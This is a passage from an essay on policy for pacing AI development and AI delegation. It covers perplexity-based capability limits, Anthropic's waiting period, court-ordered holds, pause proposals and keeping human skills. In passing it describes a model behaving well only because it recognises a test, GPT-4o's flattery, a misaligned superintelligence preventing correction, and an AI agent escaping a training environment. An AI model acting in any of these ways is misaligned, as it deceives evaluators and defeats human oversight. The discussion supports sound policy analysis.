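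An unemployment office would have an easier time, because it mainly has to test its own staff. It could slip deliberately wrong rulings into the pile that referees check, and take cases back from the AI system whenever the referees caught fewer than nine in ten of them. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the x-rays of real bags.

### Laws that run out

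A law with an expiry clause ends on a set date unless legislators renew it, while most laws stay in force until legislators vote to change them. Texas has applied expiry dates to most of its state agencies since 1977. These agencies come up for review about every twelve years and close if the legislature does nothing, and the state has abolished more than forty. An expiry date prompts a review when nothing else would, which could help with the slow problems that officials tend to ignore.

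An expiry date doesn't guarantee that legislators will review a law carefully. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed sixteen surveillance provisions that would lapse at the end of 2005, then made fourteen permanent in 2006. An expiry date can also end a law for reasons unrelated to its results. The federal ban on assault weapons lapsed in 2004 because its supporters couldn't get Congress to renew it.

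The effect of a sunset clause on AI use depends largely on whether it applies to a restriction or a permission. If a restriction expires and legislators do nothing, companies and agencies can go ahead with the use it restricted. If a permission expires, the work returns to people, and the veto powers that Lindblom blamed for slow government favor caution because they can be used to block renewal. A state could, for example, let its unemployment office use AI to decide simple claims for three years, after which adjudicators would take the claims back unless the legislature voted otherwise.

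The office may have no adjudicators left after three years, in which case legislators would have to renew the permission whatever they thought of the results. To avoid this, the state could make renewal depend on the office showing that its staff can still do the work, but it would have to check this well before the deadline.

Review clauses are milder, since the law stays in force whatever the reviewers find. They work best when someone can act on the findings quickly, as governments could under the ozone treaty. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. That is frequent for a law, but the best models' time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year.

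### Learning from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks before, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system to which anyone in aviation can report mistakes, and it has since collected more than two million reports. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Near misses are much more common than crashes, so people who learn from them get feedback earlier and with far less harm.

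Many people want a system for reporting AI incidents. OpenAI included incident reporting in a set of policy ideas in April 2026. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called this a good idea, but also pointed to OpenAI executives' part in lobbying for policies that suit the industry. The White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents. California's experience was less encouraging, since the first big incident after SB 53 took effect didn't meet the law's definition of an incident.

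Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to study how much AI was speeding up its research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to keep it from competitors, but a weaker reason to keep it from a confidential body like NASA's, which could study the details and publish only the lessons.

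Even an excellent reporting system would miss some of these harms. A pilot can report that a plane flew too low, but nobody files a report about a drop in flight school applications. To detect gradual losses of skill or influence, somebody has to collect figures regularly, even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Staying able to work without AI

In March 2019, hackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company. The company refused to pay and switched many of its plants to manual work. Some retired employees came back because they remembered how to run things on paper. The attack cost tens of millions of dollars, but the company kept producing, partly because its automation was recent enough that people who had worked without it were still alive, nearby and willing to help.

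Keeping this ability makes delegation easier to reverse. An office could have staff decide a random tenth of its cases unaided, much like the "human alongside the loop" practice that Martin and colleagues recommend. Suppose it handles 10,000 cases a year, each taking two hours by hand or half an hour with AI. Using AI for everything would take 5,000 hours of staff time. Doing a tenth by hand would take

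(9,000 × 0.5) + (1,000 × 2) = 6,500 hours.

That is 30 percent more than full delegation, but still only about a third of the 20,000 hours that the office used to need.

A company that pays the extra 30 percent may lose business to one that doesn't, which is the pressure Kulveit and colleagues warn about. A regulator can relieve that pressure by requiring every company to do the same. The European Union's rules for banks and insurers come fairly close. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to have tested plans for leaving the technology suppliers they rely on for important work. But a bank's plan can be to switch to another supplier. If both suppliers sell AI systems, the plan protects the bank against a supplier's bankruptcy but doesn't require anyone to relearn the job.

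It is also unclear how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors did many colonoscopies without AI and may still have become worse at them. A skill that has been given up can sometimes be recovered. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the 2000s, when satellites had made it seem unnecessary, and brought it back in 2015 because of the danger of cyberattacks. But navigation by the stars had textbooks and fixed methods, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had gone on teaching it throughout, so it was easier to recover than the ability to judge whether a claimant is telling the truth.

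### A limit on the size of each step

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed controlling the steps themselves by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. To pass each limit, developers would have to show they had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

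This is an attempt to enforce small steps. Developers would advance a certain distance, check whether they could still control the result, and only then advance again. It also partly resembles Etzioni's mixed scanning, because many small decisions would take place within one large agreement. But the plan depends on being able to measure how far a developer has advanced.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one eight days earlier. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Perplexity measures how surprised it is by the tokens that actually follow:

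perplexity = *e*^(average of −ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most techniques for building AI mainly draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. If so, researchers can use perplexity to anticipate new abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

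Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Crossing a window as wide as Pachocki's would have taken eleven months at the old rate, but takes about seven weeks at the new one. Steps of equal size would come seven times as often, so a limit that only spaced them evenly on this scale would leave much less time to study each one. Altman and Brockman avoid this problem by making each step wait for evidence of safeguards, as long as somebody enforces the wait.

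On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures. But he pointed out that loss measures only the first stage of training, pretraining. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models practice tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and get better at them without any change in the pretraining score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, uses OpenAI's figures to compare GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same loss, so Pachocki's measure would show almost no step between them, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

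Kaplan also argued that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that the measure is easy to game. A company subject to such a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example. A company could build a very capable model that always gave the letter Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite on any test that contained a Z. Auditors would catch that trick easily but might miss subtler ones, and they might not agree on what counts as cheating when a company changes its training method.

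Scores can also mislead when labs are honest. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) observes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 980, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400. The first scores 0.98 per token and the second 0.70, so only the second seems to have reached Pachocki's window. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead easily fixes this.

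Pachocki can answer some of these objections, because he proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity doesn't cover advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal even though they think reinforcement learning alone might turn existing models into a superhuman AI researcher. In keeping with Lindblom, they see it as a first standard that people could amend as they discovered its faults. But they want an independent party to judge compliance, and Pachocki didn't name one. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

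The education researcher Stephen Downes reacted more bluntly in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), calling evolving limits a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh if someone outside the company can refuse to raise the limits, but about right if the company decides for itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had similarly complained that an earlier OpenAI plan described overriding state laws in much more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended.

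### Making the steps less frequent

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a simpler way to slow AI development on the same day as Altman and Brockman's announcement. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

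A two-week wait would slow AI development only slightly at today's pace, but it would greatly slow a runaway process, which is mainly what Amodei wants to prevent. If a company takes six months to build each model, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 percent, and by less if the previous model keeps helping in the meantime. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. However fast AI became, a company that followed the rule could complete at most 26 cycles a year in which one model improves the next, or about four with a 90-day wait.

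A two-week wait may be long enough to reveal some faults but not others. OpenAI's users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but a model that behaves well only because it recognizes a test could easily go undetected for two weeks. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January and says it used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. This supports longer delays, because it suggests the company had useful work to do while it waited.

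These are voluntary steps by a company in a race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that good practices can spread between companies, but thinks that even Anthropic's best are far from adequate. He also thinks that a company that stays in front to set an example makes its rivals hurry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and wants a law that applies such limits to everyone. The law would also include risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

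### A brake that needs a judge

Amodei had called for legislation earlier in the year. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

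The bill that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026, would have given the government less power to stop a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Amodei wrote in the November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

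Judges can act quickly. A US federal court can issue a temporary order within a day, long before a trial. The difficulty is assembling the proof. The brake works in time only if

time to gather proof + time in court < time from proof becoming possible to harm.

The word "imminent" makes the right-hand side smaller, because the government can't win until the catastrophe is close. It might win if a test showed that a model due for release next week could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the danger built up over ten years, the government would lose every case until it was too late for a win to help.

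Asbestos regulation in the US shows how heavy the burden of proof can be even after harm has occurred. The Environmental Protection Agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. In 1991 an appeals court threw out most of it, partly because the agency hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. The agency didn't ban the last type of asbestos still imported into the country until 2024.

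The court in Anthropic's approach is a good safeguard, because an official who could block any model without giving reasons could use that power to punish a company for its politics or to protect a competitor. But Congress could keep the safeguard without requiring a court case for every hold, for instance by letting the government impose a thirty-day hold when a model fails a set test and requiring it to go to court only for a longer one. Stock exchanges can similarly halt trading without first proving that a crash is coming, because a halt is short and everyone knows the rule in advance.

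### The case for one large step

Some people think that no sequence of small steps towards superintelligence is safe enough. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked developers to pause work on models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none did. In October 2025 it published a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people who seldom agree, such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

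The case for waiting to build superintelligence depends on the risk that a mistake could not be undone. Developers don't write a modern AI system line by line, so they can't simply find the faulty line and correct it. If a system far more capable than people turned out to have the wrong aims, it might prevent anyone from changing it, and people might not get the second try that trial and error requires. Waiting also keeps open the option of building superintelligence later.

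Lindblom would have objected that a plan as big as a worldwide ban relies on many assumptions that could be wrong and needs the consent of many parties who could refuse. If ten governments each had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). The same arithmetic applies to a plan that needs ten assumptions to be right.

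But a ban needs fewer correct forecasts than most big plans. Its supporters need to know only that nobody can predict well enough what superintelligence would do. A ban would also arguably keep the world close to its present position, where Lindblom wanted officials to stay, because superintelligence is itself a large step. But enforcement would require governments to inspect computing facilities around the world, which would be a large departure from existing policy, and cheaper training methods could let developers escape the inspectors. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can sometimes agree on a large step despite the risk of vetoes, though it required far fewer companies to change what they made than a ban would.

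Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits would be great. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead is long enough for a six-week delay but not for a ban of unknown length, so a lasting ban would need China's agreement. Supporters of a ban mostly accept this, which is why they want a treaty.

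AI companies have moved some way towards the people who wanted them to stop. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and Pachocki have called for an international body that could slow development if necessary. None of this amounts to a ban. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of one of the biggest AI companies was asking for someone to limit it. The mockery is a bit unfair, since a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But it has some merit, because developers that could slow down are still waiting for one another.

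### Whether a pause can be undone

A government can repeal a pause, but that doesn't restore the earlier situation. Larsen and colleagues warn of an overhang, which is progress that builds up while a limit prevents anyone from using it. Suppose AI normally improves by one unit a month, and researchers keep finding better methods at half the usual rate during a twelve-month pause. When the pause ends, developers could advance by six units almost at once, which is the kind of large step the pause was meant to prevent.

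The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union prepared to resume while the pause was still in force, and it started testing again on September 1, 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. Within about two months, the Soviet Union had set off dozens of bombs, including the largest ever exploded. Still, the failed pause didn't prevent a more durable agreement, a 1963 treaty in which the three countries banned all but underground tests.

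Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevented. Governments could also lift a limit gradually, or restrict research into better training methods as well as the training itself. Lifting the limit gradually seems much more practical, because research is harder to monitor than a large computing cluster.

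A pause can also be hard to end. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and promised to reconsider by 1990. The ban is still in force, and lifting it would take three-quarters of the votes. A ban on superintelligence might also last long after the danger had passed, especially since the conditions for lifting it, broad scientific agreement and strong public support, are hard to meet. Meanwhile, people would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and lifting the ban later could not undo those deaths.

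A ban on superintelligence would also not affect most delegation to AI. During a ten-year pause, an unemployment office could use existing models to decide claims while its last human adjudicators retired.
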